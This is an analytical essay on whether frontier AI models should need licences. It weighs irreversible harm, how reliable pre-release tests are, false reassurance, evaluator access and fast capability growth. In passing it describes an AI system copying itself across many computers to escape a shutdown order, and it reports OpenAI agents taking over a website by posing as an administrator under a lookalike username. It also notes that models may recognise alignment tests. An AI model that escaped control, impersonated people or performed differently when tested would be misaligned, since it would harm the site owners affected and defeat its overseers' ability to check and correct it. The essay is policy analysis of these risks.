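*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which one sector after another can adopt a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be harmful. Society learns about the danger over time, and if the technology proves harmful, some of the sectors already using it can't switch back. The best policy in the model is gradual adoption, typically slow at first and faster later. Companies that don't bear all the harm don't follow this path on their own initiative. A single rule for every sector helps but generally can't fix the problem completely.

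A simpler example shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose a technology is worth 10 a year for ten years and has a 10% chance of being harmful. A safe one-year trial would reveal whether it is harmful but would forgo the first year's benefit.

| Case | Use it everywhere now | Try it for a year first |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of 20, and users can then switch it off | 89 | 81 |
| Harm of 200, and nobody can switch it off | 80 | 81 |
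| The same, but the trial detects the danger only half the time | 80 | 75.5 |
| Nobody can switch it off, the trial is reliable, and growth doubles both the later benefits and the harm | 150 | 162 |

In the second row, immediate use brings 100 in benefits less an expected harm of 20, or 80. After a trial, society has a 90% chance of getting 90 in benefits, for an expected value of 81. If users could switch the technology off, starting now and fixing any problem later would be better.

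The last row resembles one of Acemoglu and Lensman's more surprising results, that faster growth can make slower adoption optimal. Waiting gives up only the first and least productive year, while faster growth would make any disaster larger. The result holds in their model when the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. It might not hold if faster progress made AI safer, for instance by improving defences against hacking.

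The third row matters most for licensing. A trial that misses half of the dangers is worse here than no trial, because society loses a year of benefits and learns too little. The economist Joshua Gans, in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. This approach suits harms that build up with use, such as bad medical advice, much better than it suits an agent that might escape, because the agent could escape during the experiment.

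Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles modelled the choice between testing and liability in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In their model, nobody knows in advance how much an algorithm will harm outsiders. Neither requiring official approval nor requiring tests alone produces the best outcome. But if testing is cheap, compulsory tests combined with liability come close, even when developers can't pay for all the harm. That makes sense if the tests catch the largest harms and leave mostly those a developer can afford. The conclusion is much weaker if tests are expensive or unreliable.

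### Nobody can sue after an irreversible catastrophe

Lawsuits, recalls and boycotts come after something has gone wrong, so they help only if people survive to respond and can still stop the harm. A catastrophe short of extinction might leave the courts intact but unable to help. For instance, if an AI system had copied itself to thousands of computers in many countries, its developer would have no way to obey a court order to switch it off.

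Insurance and punitive damages for smaller accidents could take effect earlier, but neither reliably covers the largest disasters. The main argument for review before release, or before internal use, is therefore that some harm can't be undone, and none of the alternatives fully solves that problem.

But irreversibility alone doesn't justify review, since a patient who dies because review delayed an AI-designed drug by a month can't be compensated either. A catastrophe differs in its size and in leaving no chance to correct the mistake later. The argument therefore applies only to the few models that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, not to every chatbot.

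### Will smaller accidents give warning?

Opponents of licensing can reply that a catastrophe probably won't come out of nowhere. If small accidents happen k times as often as catastrophes, and they occur independently, the chance that a catastrophe comes before any small accident is

1/(k + 1).

If small accidents are ten times as common, this is about 9%. But governments don't always act on the first warning. If they act only after three, the chance that a catastrophe comes first is

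1 − (10/11)³ ≈ 25%.

With small accidents 1,000 times as common, it falls to about 0.3%. Nobody knows the true ratio for AI.

Some evidence suggests that people do respond without a licensing law. Ajeya Cotra of METR notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training after the summer's incidents. On 30 September, METR's president told a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents what evaluators had observed, in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

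But if a company keeps the warning from an accident to itself, it may improve its own precautions while its rivals repeat the mistake. When OpenAI's agents took over a German-language website in May, they posed as one of its administrators, using a username that differed from the real one only by a Cyrillic letter. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the incident for months before it became public.

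### The cost of false reassurance

Review can also make things worse by reassuring people too much. Suppose an AI agent makes a dangerous mistake in 2% of tasks, and its users check its work and catch three-quarters of those mistakes, leaving 0.5%. A government review then halves the agent's mistake rate to 1%, but users see the official approval and stop checking, so the rate of harm doubles from 0.5% to 1%.

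It is unclear how often that would happen. An agency could reduce the problem by publishing what it tested and refusing to call a model "safe", but politicians and salespeople would have reasons to call it that anyway. The danger is greatest if officials treat a pass as a reason to neglect other defences, a fear Kapoor and Narayanan have about AI restrictions in general. It is smaller if the law keeps liability and incident reporting in place after approval, because the developer then still has reasons to look for faults.

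### How good does a test have to be?

Suppose 20 models in every 1,000 are dangerous, and a test catches 60% of the dangerous ones but also fails 10% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the test | 12 | 98 | 110 |
| Pass the test | 8 | 882 | 890 |

A pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 2% to 0.9% (8 of 890), and 89% of the models that fail are safe. The test could still be worth using if dangerous models do enough harm. If releasing a dangerous model does 1,000 units of harm and blocking a safe one does 20, the test prevents 12,000 units of harm and causes 1,960 for every 1,000 models tested. If releasing a dangerous model does only 100 units of harm, the test prevents 1,200, which is less than the 1,960 it causes.

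A weak test can therefore justify review for catastrophic risks even if it is useless for ordinary ones. But the calculation depends on the 60% and the 10%, and nobody has comparable figures for loss of control. To measure them, researchers would need a set of models already known to be dangerous, and they have only artificial ones that they trained to misbehave. Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

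### What evaluators could establish in 2026

An outside evaluation before release can be limited. METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, relying mainly on information Anthropic provided, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests itself, with ten business days of access. It received no payment, but Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. A licensing agency could demand more time and direct access, and some of the bills in Congress would give it both.

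More access wouldn't solve the harder problem, which is that the methods used to assess a model may not reveal how risky it is. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report concluding that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of their alignment training or the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and covered one company's document, so it doesn't show that better evidence is impossible to produce.

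A licensing agency could reasonably accept the argument that a model is safe because it is too weak to be dangerous, but this argument will stop working as models improve. The agency would then need evidence about how a capable model will behave when it has the chance to do harm, which is what the tests measure least well. METR (2026) warned in March that the results of Anthropic's alignment tests might be less reliable because models can recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the same limitation, along with the possibility that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow.

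Two reviews of another risk show how much depends on judgment. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. It was persuaded partly by evidence from after the model's release, including the lack of public reports that the model had automated a major field. An official deciding whether to permit the release would not have had that evidence.

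In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If the law had required a licence for models past that threshold, Anthropic and METR might have disagreed about whether these models needed one.

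METR had seen a great deal of confidential material by then. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. A licensing agency would face the same uncertainty, and outsiders would struggle to judge whether it had decided well. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can check their conclusions and rival companies can copy methods that work.

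### Tests that go out of date

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the same assessment found AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI's contribution to AI research.

On 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the length of task a model can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. They measure length by how long a skilled person would take, and the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that pace continues, the length grows by a factor of

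- 2^(1.5/3.6) ≈ 1.3 during a 45-day review
- 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10 in a year
- 2^(18/3.6) = 32 in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect.

A 45-day review is short enough for its results to remain useful, but models may outgrow the tests named in a law before the law takes effect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that in Anthropic's August report, the best task-based tests of automated research had already saturated, meaning that models did too well for the tests to show differences between them.

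Harder tests are expensive because evaluators pay skilled people to do the tasks to find out how long they take. Assuming 100 tasks and a wage of $100 an hour, it would cost $810,000 to have three people attempt every task if each attempt took 27 hours. Tasks ten times as long would cost $8.1 million and take most of two months, even if all the attempts ran at the same time. AI can't yet take over the design work. METR asked models to invent new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agency may therefore still need people to write the tests, even as models improve very quickly at checkable work.

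A licence could also require checks that don't depend on such tests. Inspectors can check whether a developer's sandbox blocks internet access, or hire hackers to try to steal a model's parameters. Inspecting safeguards once before release may not be enough, since Anthropic disclosed in August that a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for 11 months. For hacking and biological weapons, a test that finds a dangerous ability is strong evidence because the model has demonstrated it, but finding nothing is weaker evidence because another user might get more out of the same model.

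Because the evidence is so uneven, many cases would depend on who had the burden of proof. If developers had to prove that they wouldn't lose control of a highly capable model, an honest agency might have to refuse every application, which would turn licensing into a ban on frontier models. If officials had to prove that a model was dangerous, they could stop one that had demonstrated an alarming ability, but would usually have to allow one whose danger was uncertain. Anderljung and colleagues' option of a closely watched release was meant for these uncertain cases, though it can't work for open-weight models.
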